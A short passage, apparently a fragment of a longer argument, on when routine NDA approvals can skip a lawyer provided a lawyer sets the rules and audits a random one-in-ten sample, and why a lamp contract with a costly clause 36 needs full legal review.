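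Approving standard NDAs without a lawyer is reasonable if a lawyer has written the rules and regularly reads a random sample of the approved agreements. Reading one in ten would take her about 22 hours a year and give her an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 breaches. Approving the lamp contract without a lawyer would be a mistake, because clause 36 alone could cost the owner more than a lawyer would charge to read all 40 clauses.
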